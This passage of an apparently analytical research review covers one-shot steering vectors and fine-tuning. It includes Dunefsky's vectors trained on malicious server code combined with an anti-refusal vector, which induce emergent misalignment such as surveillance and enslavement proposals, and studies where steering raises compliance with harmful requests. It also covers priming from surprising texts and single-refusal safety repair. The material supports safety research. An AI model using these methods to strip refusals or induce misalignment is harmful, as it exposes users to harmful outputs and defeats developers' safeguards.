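Dunefsky also counted how many of the first 100 answers to each question contained certain words, this time without discarding any answers. The table gives some of these counts. Its first four columns of numbers are for the four harmful-code vectors, each combined with the anti-refusal vector.

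| Question and word | Deletes files | Leaks account file | Runs visitor's commands | Opens remote access | Anti-refusal only | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler of the world: "surveil" | 2 | 27 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruler of the world: "suppress" | 3 | 18 | 19 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One wish: "power" | 11 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Dinner party: "Hitler" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick money: "scam" | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
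| Gender roles: "nurturing" | 2 | 33 | 26 | 7 | 26 | 0 |

The counts for the ruler question are the most convincing, since neither word appeared without a harmful-code vector. The four vectors also differ a lot. Hitler was on the guest list in 17 answers with the vector trained on remote access, and in one answer with each of the others.

The last two rows are weaker evidence. The unsteered model mentioned scams as often as the steered ones, probably to warn against them, and counting words doesn't distinguish warnings from recommendations. On gender roles, 26 answers contained "nurturing" in the control, which used the anti-refusal vector alone. Two of the harmful-code vectors left that number about the same or slightly higher, and the other two reduced it sharply. The stereotypes therefore seem to come mostly from suppressing refusals rather than from the harmful code.

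Dunefsky didn't train a vector on a harmless snippet as a further control, so the experiment can't rule out that any vector optimised to force unexpected code into an answer would disturb the model's other answers. This is unlikely, because a general disturbance wouldn't obviously produce answers about surveillance and suppression.

### How much the four vectors share

The four vectors have something in common, but each is mostly different from the others. The cosines between them ranged from 0.217 to 0.374, with a median of 0.272. Two random directions in the same 5,120-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value. If the model had a single direction for misalignment and one example were enough to find it, the four vectors should be nearly parallel.

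The noise model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much the vectors share. In that model, the cosine between two single vectors is about ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + *s*²), where μ is the shared part. A cosine of 0.272 then means the shared part makes up about 27% of a vector's squared length, and each vector has a cosine of about 0.52 with the shared part. Averaging all four vectors should raise that to about 0.77. Dunefsky steered with the average and skimmed some of the answers, which still looked misaligned, and one included a proposal to enslave humanity. This fits the idea that the shared part causes the misalignment, although Dunefsky didn't run the full evaluation on the average.

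The shared part, μ, could contain hacking or system commands, with or without general misalignment, because all four snippets attack a server and all four vectors came from the same kind of request. Dunefsky trained a fifth vector that helps to separate these possibilities, using a request for the most fun way to pass the time, in three words, and the target answer "Killing all humans". This vector was directly misaligned and involved no code. Its cosines with the four code vectors ranged from 0.080 to 0.115, with a median of 0.095.

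A cosine of 0.095 is well above chance but very low, since less than 1% of either vector's squared length lies along the other. If there is a common direction for misalignment, it is a small part of each vector. That part could still account for most of the effect on unrelated questions if the rest of the vector has little influence there. Testing this would require steering with the common component alone, or removing it to see whether the misalignment disappears.

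Dunefsky concluded that one example is enough to find a simple direction that causes misalignment, though it is not the only such direction. Many of the answers were still harmless even with the vectors applied.

### Stronger steering brings back the code

An operator might try to fix the partial effect by increasing the steering strength, as Dunefsky did with the remote-access vector and the question about ruling the world. At low strength, most answers were harmless. As the strength rose, more answers were misaligned in ways that suited the question, such as proposing to suppress dissent, but coherence fell. At high strength, the model began to write code and talk about hacking. It also kept using the word "flag", which Dunefsky traced to "capture the flag", a common type of cybersecurity exercise.

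Word counts confirmed the pattern. Words related to general misalignment mostly peaked in frequency at lower strengths, and words related to cybersecurity at higher ones. Code is a spurious feature of the example if the goal is a vector for general misalignment, and increasing the strength brought out this feature instead of more of the general behaviour.

Dunefsky gave an explanation but called it extremely speculative. At moderate strength, the answer has to fit both the vector and the question. Nothing about remote access fits a question about ruling the world, so only the vector's general information, that the answer should be bad, has an effect. At high strength, the vector has more influence than the question, so the specific information about remote access shows up in the answer.

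The geometry of steering makes the second half of this plausible. Each layer of a model like Qwen rescales its input to a standard size, so the direction of *h* + α*v* matters more than its length. Suppose *h* and *v* are perpendicular. If α*v* is half as long as *h*, the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activation *h*. If α*v* is three times as long, the similarity falls to 0.32, and later layers receive mostly the vector.

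The text breaks down at high strength, which could also explain part of the pattern. A word like "suppress" usually appears in a coherent sentence about politics, and such sentences become rare. Fragments of code might persist at higher strengths. The count of general words would then fall even if the vector's meaning didn't change. The test covered one vector and one question, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

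Steering with vectors made from far more data can also put code in the model's answers. In *Emergent misalignment on a budget*, Pepe and Tipirneni (2025) fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter version of the same model on the insecure-code dataset, changing one layer at a time. They averaged the differences between the fine-tuned and original models' activations at that layer, and steered the original model with the resulting vector. For three of the four layers they tried, the vector caused misaligned answers, including contempt for women and totalitarian plans, and some answers contained suspicious code. To match the fine-tuned model's misalignment, they had to steer so strongly that the text became less coherent than the fine-tuned model's. They concluded that a single vector at one layer captures only part of the effect.

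### Why one example might have been enough

In a comment on Dunefsky's post, Jan Betley asked why a single example had been enough, when a varied dataset had been crucial for emergent misalignment in the fine-tuning experiments. Betley suggested that fine-tuning pushes a model to memorise its training examples, unless they are varied enough that a general solution is easier to learn. On this explanation, a steering vector can't memorise the example, so training finds a general solution directly.

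Dunefsky largely agreed. A vector in this model has 5,120 adjustable numbers, while full fine-tuning can change about 14 billion. Training only a vector is a strong form of *regularization*, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Dunefsky added that the loss might also have helped, because its target was a set probability instead of the maximum, and planned to test this by changing one part of the method at a time.

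The experiment gives a reason to think that a vector can memorise. At high strength, the remote-access vector made the model talk about hacking when asked about politics, so the vector had retained a good deal about its example. Dunefsky also preferred the set-probability loss partly because it avoided promoting one snippet too much, which would hardly be a concern if vectors couldn't do that. A vector of a few thousand numbers probably has less room for detail than a full set of weights, but enough to store something specific about one short text.

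The two explanations make different predictions, and four runs on the same snippet could separate them:

- If the small number of adjustable values is what matters, a vector trained with the usual loss should also cause broad misalignment.
- If the loss is what matters, fine-tuning all the weights on one snippet with the set-probability loss should cause it too.
- The other two runs, a vector with the set-probability loss and full fine-tuning with the usual loss, would serve as comparisons.

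Dunefsky's original experiment is one of these four runs. Without the other three, the explanation that Betley and Dunefsky mostly agreed on remains untested.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* provides some evidence against explaining everything by the loss. It followed models through fine-tuning on insecure code and found that emergent misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the coding task. Fitting the training data more closely therefore made the misalignment broader, whereas under the loss explanation a looser fit should keep the behaviour general. Both could be true, since those models had thousands of different examples and fitting a single snippet closely may have a different effect. But it would be risky to assume that stopping early always favours general behaviour.

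The choice of example probably also mattered. Dunefsky reported in a footnote that less obviously malicious code had no visible effect on unrelated answers, and suggested that the model was worse than GPT-4o at recognising such code as malicious. This fits the Bayesian account from the beginning of the report. A careless programmer is about as likely as a hostile one to write a subtle security hole, so it is weak evidence for "harm the user". Code that deletes everything on the server is hard to explain as carelessness, so one blatant example can provide evidence that many subtle ones don't, if the model already understands what the code does.

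Misalignment may also be unusually easy to steer towards. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the behaviours that responded most strongly to steering vectors, while steering towards a formatting rule, such as starting every sentence with a vowel, often failed. One example may therefore work less well for a more unusual behaviour.

Dunefsky tested only one model, which matters because emergent misalignment from fine-tuning varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found it consistently across repeated training runs in only two of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. These fine-tuning results don't directly predict how many models would respond to a one-shot vector.

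### A vector made from 6,000 prompts

A later experiment covered more models but used much more data. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, took Qwen3.5-27B and fine-tuned a copy of it on the 6,000 insecure-code examples. They then ran the original and the copy on the same 6,000 requests for code, without the answers, and averaged the differences:

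*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*′(*q*) − *a*(*q*)]

Here *a*(*q*) is the original model's average activation over the tokens of request *q*, and *a*′(*q*) is the fine-tuned copy's. Each difference compares the two models' activations on the same text, so the vector is the average change that fine-tuning made. They computed one vector for each layer. In the main experiment, they added the vectors to the original model at four middle layers, with a steering strength of 3, while the model processed the prompt and during the next three generation steps.

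The steered model gave coherent, harmful answers to 35.3% of the 300 requests in HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful instructions in ten categories. The fine-tuned copy did so for 28.7%, and the original never did. On 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a similar test, the rates were 23.3% for steering and 19.8% for fine-tuning. Steering also had the higher rate on both tests in all five other models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

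The size of the gap in Qwen3.5-27B is less certain. On HEx-PHI it is 20 answers out of 300. A separate comparison of layers on StrongREJECT gave 33.5% instead of 23.3% with the same four layers and strength, a bigger difference than the one between steering and fine-tuning. Steering at a strength of 3 also applies three times the average change from fine-tuning, so the steered model doesn't simply reproduce the fine-tuned one without the new weights.

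Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, while emergent misalignment concerns its answers to harmless questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats weakened refusal as a related but distinct failure. A model that writes fake reviews on request does what its user wanted, unlike one that answers a question about its wish by saying it would enslave humanity. Cao and colleagues' steering vector may work mainly by suppressing refusals, an effect Dunefsky measured with a separate vector. Cao's experiment is therefore weak evidence for emergent misalignment in the sense that Betley and Dunefsky studied.

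Cao and colleagues included the harmless-code control that Dunefsky's study lacked. They fine-tuned another copy of the model on 6,000 examples of secure code and made vectors from it in the same way. Steering with these vectors gave no harmful answers on either test, and all but one of the 613 answers were coherent. The effect of the first set of vectors therefore depends on the code being insecure. The copy fine-tuned on secure code nevertheless complied with 15.0% of the HEx-PHI requests. Fine-tuning on harmless code had also weakened its refusals, in a way that the average difference in activations didn't capture.

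Steering strength again had a narrow useful range. In a separate test on StrongREJECT, Cao and colleagues added the vectors at the first 16 layers. The rate of coherent, harmful answers was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 8.6% at 2 and 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. The fall reflected a loss of coherence rather than a return to safe behaviour. At a strength of 3, only 63 of the 313 answers were coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. At 5, only four were coherent. Cao and colleagues caution that their five measurements don't establish that the jump between 2 and 2.5 is a sudden transition.

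They also report a "code-semantic score", which measures how much unnecessary programming content appears in the harmful answers, from 0 for none to 100 for answers that consist almost entirely of it. On HEx-PHI, the average was 14.5 with steering and 27.0 with fine-tuning, and on StrongREJECT it was 11.4 and 40.3. The steered model's harmful answers therefore contained less of this spurious content on average. However, each average covers only the harmful answers from that model, so the two models' scores come from partly different requests.

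This seems to conflict with Dunefsky's finding that strong steering brings out code. The results may differ because averaging over 6,000 requests removed the details of any particular attack. They may also differ because Cao and colleagues stopped steering shortly after the answer began, so the model wrote the rest without further steering towards code. They didn't make a vector from a single request, which would have been the most direct comparison with Dunefsky's experiment.

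### A one-shot vector for describing pictures

The same kind of search can also look for a vector that improves a model's behaviour. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) built on earlier one-shot steering work by Dunefsky and Cohan. They tried to stop vision-language models, which take a picture and a text as input, from describing objects that weren't in the picture. Their one example was a photograph of giraffes with two descriptions written by the model. The better description mentioned only giraffes and their surroundings, and the worse one added an ostrich.

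The search made the better description more likely and the worse one less likely. Shi and colleagues thought that one example might not be enough to reach a good solution in a limited number of steps, so they added a regularising term to the loss:

γ · distance(*v*, *E*)

The term pulls the vector *v* towards a reference point *E*, which they called a generative anchor. To make the anchor, they gave the model's description of a picture to an image generator, then subtracted a scaled encoding of the generated picture from a scaled encoding of the original. If the description mentions an ostrich that isn't in the original, the generated picture should contain one, and the anchor should point away from it. They set the weight γ so that this term was about as large as the part of the loss that came from the descriptions. The anchor therefore strongly influenced the vector, which depended on information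 from the image generator as well as from the example.

With LLaVA-v1.5, one of the two models they tested, the share of descriptions that mentioned at least one nonexistent object fell from 53.0% to 28.8%. *Recall*, the share of real objects that the descriptions mentioned, fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. The descriptions had become slightly less complete, but most of the improvement came from leaving out nonexistent objects.

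Shi and colleagues chose the giraffe photograph by having the model answer each question in a pool several times and picking the one where the quality of its answers varied most. They also trained vectors on ten randomly chosen examples. In this comparison, the share of descriptions with false objects fell to 24.6% on average with the random examples and to 25.8% with the selected one. But recall fell to 67.4% with the random examples and stayed at 77.6% with the selected one. A typical single example was therefore enough to produce the target behaviour, and the careful choice mainly kept the model from also leaving out objects that were in the picture.

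The effect here also depended on the vector's strength. At strengths below 1, the vector made the model describe fewer objects that weren't there, whichever layer Shi and colleagues tried. Above 1, it still helped in the first five layers, but in layers 10 to 22 it made the model describe more of them.

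## Fine-tuning on one surprising sentence

A model fine-tuned on a single example can also apply what it learned too broadly, an effect that Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured. Their text about vermilion ends with the claim that it is the colour people most often associate with joy. After training on this text, a model called sand, human skin and polluted water vermilion.

They named this spread *priming*, after the effect in psychology in which exposure to one thing influences a person's response to something related.

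### One text per training run

Sun and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 1,320 short texts, a dataset they named Outlandish. Each text ends in one of 12 keywords, which come from four themes:

- Colours: mauve, vermilion, purple
- Places: Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada
- Jobs: nutritionist, electrician, teacher
- Foods: ramen, haggis, spaghetti

Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories that run from true facts to nonsense. In one of the dull texts, a visitor to an art gallery hears that the sculptor is from Tajikistan. In one of the false ones, a compass measures the temperature of a geyser and its needle points towards the nearest haggis. The last category contains fantastical stories with their words shuffled. Because all 110 texts share the same keyword, differences in priming among them can't come from the keyword.

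Sun and colleagues used a separate training run for each text. The text replaced one of the eight items in every minibatch, the group of items used for a single update to the weights. The run lasted 20 minibatches when the other items were instructions with answers, and 40 when they were Wikipedia articles. The models were two sizes of PaLM 2, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and the 7-billion-parameter Llama.

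### Two scores

After each run, they gave the model the beginning of the text it had learned, and also unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". They recorded the probability of the keyword as the next word and compared it with the probability before training. With *k* for the keyword and *c* for the part of the text that comes before it, the *memorization score* is

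*S*_mem = *P*_after(*k* | *c*) / *P*_before(*k* | *c*)

The *priming score* is the average of the same ratio over the test prompts *t* on the keyword's theme:

*S*_prime = average over *t* of *P*_after(*k* | *t*) / *P*_before(*k* | *t*)

Here is an example with made-up probabilities for "vermilion".

| What the model has to continue | Before training | After training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learned text | 0.00001 | 0.8 | 80,000 |
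| A sentence on the colour of sand | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 200 |
| A sentence on the colour of polluted water | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 50 |
| A sentence on the colour of skin | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 20 |

The memorization score is 80,000, and the priming score is 90, the average of 200, 50 and 20. The priming score measures relative change, so a word can have a high score and still be rare. Here, the average probability of "vermilion" on the three test prompts is still only about 0.01, so a user would see it in roughly one in a hundred answers.

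Sun and colleagues therefore also had the model generate text, and confirmed that the keyword appeared more often as the scores rose. In some cases the change was large enough to replace an answer that had been highly probable. Before fine-tuning, for example, a model gave a fairly high probability to grey as the colour of sand, but afterwards it gave a higher one to vermilion.

### Surprising words spread further

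They then tested whether any of eight measurements made before training could predict how much a text would prime. These included the text's length, its readability and how well the model predicted the text as a whole. The most reliable predictor was the probability the model gave to the keyword at the end of the text. The lower this probability was, the more the keyword spread after training. Priming occurred below a rough threshold of 0.001, and there was very little above it. The pattern held for all 12 keywords, in all three model families and with both kinds of ordinary training data.

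This correlation isn't built into the scores. The memorization score divides by the keyword's starting probability, so a low starting probability inflates it. The priming score divides by the keyword's probability on the test prompts, which are the same for every text that ends in "vermilion", so differences in priming between those texts must come from what training did.

Three appearances of the odd text were enough to make the link between keyword probability and priming clear, even in a variation where the text appeared only once in every 20 minibatches. A false claim could easily appear three times in a large training set without anyone noticing.

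The spread was mostly limited to the same theme. A model that had learned the vermilion text was much less likely to answer "vermilion" when asked for a country or a job than when asked for a colour, although the probability rose slightly for countries and jobs too. The text fits at least three rules: vermilion is the colour of joy, the answer to any question about colour is vermilion, and the answer to every question is vermilion. The model's behaviour was closest to the second rule. Nothing in the text limits the rule to colours, so the limit presumably comes from the model's prior, which already treats colours as a group.

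Sun and colleagues also trained on two texts at once, each from a different theme, and each caused as much priming as it did alone. They didn't test two texts on the same theme, where a second colour might have competed with vermilion.

An earlier paper by Sun, Miller and colleagues, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), examined how long such effects last. They trained an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model on false facts, such as mammals having appeared 79 million years ago, and it then answered 79 when asked how fast mammals run. After training on a false fact only ten times, the model still recalled some of the fact's keywords 10,000 training steps later.

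Surprise doesn't seem to explain all of the priming in that study. Ordinary texts with the same keywords caused less priming than the false facts, as expected, but so did shuffled versions of the false facts. A keyword should be at least as hard to predict in a shuffled text as in a readable sentence. Perhaps the model has to be able to read the text as a claim about something for the keyword to cause as much priming.

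### The same text in a prompt

For comparison, Sun and colleagues put each of the 1,320 texts into a prompt for the smaller PaLM 2 model, without training on it. The prompt introduced the text as a very strange story that the writer had learned was true. The text was followed by a sentence stating that it had many strange consequences, and then by one of the test prompts. The link between keyword probability and priming was much weaker than after training, though still somewhat visible for a few keywords, such as "electrician".

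The weak link between how surprising a keyword is and how much priming it causes doesn't show how much priming the prompts caused overall. The link could be weak because texts in a prompt caused hardly any priming, or because they caused plenty whether or not the keyword was surprising. The second explanation is plausible because the prompt's wording invites the model to apply the story elsewhere. Placing just the text before the question would have matched the training runs more closely. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models often generalise more flexibly from information in a prompt than from fine-tuning on it, but they studied useful inferences rather than the spread of a stray word.

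### Why surprise might matter

Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism. They tested the idea that learning a surprising keyword requires a larger change to the model, which might also affect its other outputs more. For example, raising a keyword's probability to nearly 1 takes a larger change from 0.00001 than from 0.1. If this idea is right, priming should grow in step with memorization during training. Over the first five training steps, it did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. The relationship was also weaker in the instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2, which has the same architecture, so the difference must come at least partly from a model's earlier training.

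A more detailed account comes from Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They studied why models forget old facts while learning new ones, and treated the model's store of facts as a matrix *W*. Each question has a vector *k*, its *key*, and each possible answer *y* has a vector *u*_y. The model's score for an answer is *u*_y · *Wk*, and a higher score means a higher probability. One training step on a new fact with key *k*₁ and answer *a* changes the matrix by

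Δ*W* = η (*u*_a − *ū*) *k*₁ᵀ

where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. On a different question with key *k*₂, the score of answer *y* then changes by

η [*u*_y · (*u*_a − *ū*)] × (*k*₁ · *k*₂)

Only the last factor, the overlap between the two keys, depends on the second question. If both keys have length 1, the overlap is their cosine similarity, ρ.

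When training changes the scores for the vermilion text, the scores on the sand question change by ρ times as much. So if training multiplies the odds of "vermilion" in the text by *F*, it multiplies the odds on the sand question by about *F*^ρ. The next table assumes that training always ends with a keyword probability of 0.8, and that the text and the sand question have an overlap of 0.3.

| Keyword probability before training | Rise in odds on the learned text | Rise in odds on the sand question |
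|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.001 | 4,000 times | 12 times |
| 0.00001 | 400,000 times | 48 times |

The more surprising keyword spreads further, as Sun and colleagues found. The account also gives a reason why keywords spread less outside their theme. A question about jobs has less in common with a text about a colour, and if the overlap between them were 0.05, the 48 in the last row would fall to 1.9.

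But in the table, the spread grows smoothly as the keyword becomes less likely, with no threshold, and it is already substantial at a probability of 0.001, where Sun and colleagues saw priming begin. Under this account, priming and memorization should also rise together for any one text. That fits PaLM 2, but it would fit Llama and Gemma only if the overlap varied enough between texts to hide the pattern. Kaplan and colleagues designed their model to study forgetting and describe it as qualitative, so it may be unfair to expect a precise match.

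Their evidence for the role of overlap is strong, though it comes from thousands of facts instead of one. They taught the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 which countries some invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With 10,000 new facts, its accuracy on real places it knew before the training fell by 10.3 percentage points after the realistic names and by 2.1 points after the identifiers. Partly random names caused drops between these two, and the drops were larger when the names overlapped more with those of real cities. With a million facts, accuracy fell by 39 points after the realistic names and by no more than 4 after the identifiers.

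If unfamiliarity alone made new facts damaging, the identifiers should have done as much damage as the names. Sun and colleagues may have seen such a clean effect of surprise because their comparisons kept the keyword and test prompts the same, which probably kept the overlap fairly similar too.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) points to a narrower kind of surprise, in which a word is improbable because the model is confident of a different one, not because it has no idea what comes next. In a pilot experiment, the loss of older abilities almost disappeared when training ignored words that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and the model's uncertainty. Sun and colleagues included uncertainty about the keyword among their eight measurements and found that it predicted priming less consistently than probability did, but they tested each measurement separately and did not test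 the two together.

### Spreading the surprise over several words

Sun and colleagues developed two ways to reduce priming. The first rewrites the text so that earlier words make the keyword less surprising. For example, one original text reports a claim that the primary colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version says that bananas are normally yellow, then calls this one a bright red-orange, which makes "vermilion" much less surprising when it follows as the more accurate word.

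They tried this on the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Choosing texts for their high scores probably exaggerates the drop a little, because extreme scores are partly luck and tend to be lower on a second run. But two other kinds of rewriting, rephrasing the text with its sentences reordered and spelling out its consequences, reduced priming less, so the intermediate steps seem to matter.

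Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that a low keyword probability causes priming. The rewriting raised the probability, but it also made the text longer and added related words. The priming score also tracks only the keyword, so if the model had started to call sand red-orange, that would have counted as a success.

### Discarding the largest changes

Sun and colleagues found the second remedy by accident. Earlier work had found that keeping about the largest 10% of the weight changes from fine-tuning is enough to preserve what a model learned. When they kept only the largest 15%, both memorization and priming remained. When they kept the next 15% instead, priming fell. They therefore reversed the usual procedure. They trained the model for 20 steps, compared each weight with its starting value, undid the largest changes and kept the rest.

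Undoing the top 4% helped only a little. Undoing the top 8% cut the median priming score by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama, while memorization stayed largely intact. PaLM 2 also predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles as well as before. In the made-up example above, a 96% cut would reduce the score from 90 to 3.6, so "vermilion" would still be more likely than before training, but the difference would be hard to notice.

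The margin for error in choosing the percentage may be small. In the 2024 experiments, Sun and colleagues found that zeroing the top 20% of the changes made the model forget the false fact completely. The two studies used different models and texts, so their results don't contradict each other, but a developer would have to find a suitable percentage for each model.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) gives some independent support for the idea that a small, dominant part of the weight changes causes most of the damage. It fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters, on new facts until the model's accuracy on old ones collapsed. The change to each weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and removing the largest one returned accuracy on the old facts to nearly its original level. Removing a random pattern made no difference. This is a parallel rather than a replication,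 because it concerns forgetting after many new facts, and the largest pattern in a matrix is not the same as its largest individual changes.

Kaplan and colleagues had more success restricting the model's outputs. They penalised the model when its probabilities differed from those of a frozen copy made early in training. The usual fine-tuning lowered accuracy on old facts by about 15 percentage points, while this version lowered it by about 2 and taught the model new facts almost as well. Penalties on the size of the weight changes barely helped, possibly because they shrink harmless changes along with harmful ones. Kaplan and colleagues didn't try discarding only the largest changes.

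### Facts that don't spread far enough

Priming is a more serious problem because a model can also fail to use a new fact where it should. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on obscure facts from biomedicine and academic publishing. The models learned, for example, which gene is active in embryos and which drug targets that gene. They then had to name a drug that targets a gene active in embryos, which requires both facts.

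The models recalled at least 97% of the individual facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that chained two facts together. In runs that injected each fact separately, the highest accuracy on chained questions was 61%, with full fine-tuning. The knowledge was often present but in the wrong layer. When Dai and colleagues copied a model's internal representation of the question's subject from one layer to another, choosing the best pair of layers, accuracy on chained questions rose to between 2.2 and 6.2 times its original level.

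A model could easily generalise an example too widely in one direction and too narrowly in another, though nobody has measured both failures in the same model. It might call sand vermilion and still be unable to work out what colour to paint a room meant to make people joyful. A single number for how far an example generalises would hide this.

### From a word to a behaviour

Nobody seems to have repeated the Outlandish experiment on newer models. PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama 2 date from 2023 and early 2024, and the Gemma and Llama models were small even then. Kaplan and colleagues used slightly newer models, and their results make it plausible that new facts still disturb related old ones, but they don't show whether the 0.001 threshold still holds.

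The priming score also tracks only one word, so it would miss a model that had become more likely to make things up in general. Developers can train a model on larger sets of false statements to overwrite facts they want it to forget. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models trained this way gave substantially more false answers on unrelated tasks afterwards.

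For a designer with one example of a behaviour, the most useful part of the study is that it could offer a warning before training. Checking a keyword's probability takes one run of the model, and a very low probability would be a reason to rewrite the example. But a behaviour such as refusal has no single keyword. A model can decline in hundreds of ways, and a common opening like "I'm sorry" may be quite probable even when the refusal itself is unexpected. The designer would need to know how surprising the decision to refuse is, and Sun and colleagues measured surprise only for individual words.

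## Fine-tuning on one refusal

Training a model on one refusal can lead it to refuse other harmful requests too. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues took models that had stopped refusing after fine-tuning and trained them on a single question paired with a refusal. This eliminated most of their harmful answers, including those on subjects unrelated to the question.

The experiment addresses a problem for AI companies that let customers fine-tune models on their own data. This fine-tuning often weakens the models' refusals, even when the data are harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) confirms that very small harmful datasets can also undo refusals. A company with many customers needs a cheap repair that keeps what each customer's model has learned.

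### Before and after the repair

The question was "How can I bypass system security checks?" and the answer was "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." Zhang and colleagues trained each damaged model on this pair for ten passes, which took about a minute of GPU time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI and used a classifier to label each answer as harmful or not. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

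| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After training on one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The results were similar after several other kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and with ten times as much harmful data. The repair also worked when harmless training had made models refuse fewer harmful requests. Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 30.9% of the requests after it was trained to summarise dialogues, and to none after the repair.

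The repair barely changed performance on ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the three models to write database queries, solve maths problems and summarise dialogues, and the repair never lowered the score by more than 0.3 points. Llama 3.1, for example, scored 84.9% on the maths problems both before and after the repair.

They repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1 with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's service required. Training on database queries had raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 12.4%, and the repair returned it to 0%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 86.40 to 86.38, and its score on MT-bench, which grades open-ended answers out of 10, went from 8.96 to 8.95.

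In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) reran the repair as a baseline for their own method and got much less consistent results. They used nearly the same refusal, but three different harmful datasets and another set of test requests, StrongREJECT. The figures here are shares of safe answers, so higher is better.

| Model | Harmful dataset | No repair | After training on one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
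| Llama 3.1 8B | Smallest | 18% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Middle | 10% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Smallest | 3% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Middle | 5% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Largest | 2% | 2% |

The amount of harmful data can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues fully repaired the same Llama model after damaging it with a dataset as large as the largest one here. The content of the data and the training settings may matter more. Researchers also have little reason to tune a competitor's method carefully. Even so, the claim that one refusal is enough to repair a model, however badly it was damaged, looks too strong.

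Li and colleagues also found that the repair changed most scores on ordinary tasks by about a point but cut Llama's accuracy on database queries from 81% to 19%. They don't explain the drop. The model might have started refusing the queries or stopped following the required format, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Why one refusal could restore so many

All these models had learned to refuse harmful requests before anyone damaged them. In the Bayesian picture from the beginning of the report, that earlier training gives them a prior. Suppose a damaged model leans towards four rules with these made-up probabilities:

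| Rule | After harmful fine-tuning | After the one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.95 | 0 |
| Refuse harmful requests | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Refuse only questions about security checks | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Refuse everything | 0.005 | 0.10 |

The refusal rules out "answer everything" and fits the other three rules equally well, so the probability of "answer everything" goes to them in proportion to what each had before. "Refuse harmful requests" gets most of it because the model used to follow that rule.

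The best evidence for this account is that training on the same refusal returned each model to roughly its own original rate. Llama ended at 0%, Qwen at 10% and Mistral at 16%, in the same order as before. There would be no obvious reason for this if the example had taught a new policy from scratch. A more direct test would be to use the same example to train a model that had never learned to refuse, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one. Reinforcement learning on a single maths problem may also work mainly by bringing out an existing ability.

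One of their later experiments suggests the same thing. They searched a public dataset for the best single example to train on, and found one in which a user asks to hear something bad and the reply is "I don't understand what you're asking for." This is hardly a refusal, yet training on it lowered the rate of harmful answers from over 95% to zero in both Llama models and to 11.7% in Qwen. It may have been enough to stop the models from complying, after which their older behaviour returned. But the models might also have learned to say they didn't understand whenever a request sounded bad, and the classifier would have counted those answers as harmless too.

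### What went into choosing the example

Zhang and colleagues selected their refusal from 256 candidates, whose answers an undamaged Llama 2 had written. The selection looks for the candidate that minimises the following sum, apart from a small regularising term:

*D*(original, repaired) on harmful requests + *D*(fine-tuned, repaired) on ordinary tasks

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two models' output probabilities are. The repaired model is the fine-tuned model after training on the candidate. A good candidate therefore makes the repaired model respond to harmful requests as the original model did, and to ordinary tasks as the fine-tuned model does.

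The final training run uses one example, but choosing that example involves the original model, a set of harmful requests and data from the customer's task. A company repairing its own model has all three. A designer who wants a new behaviour doesn't have the most useful one, an earlier version of the model that already behaves as wanted.

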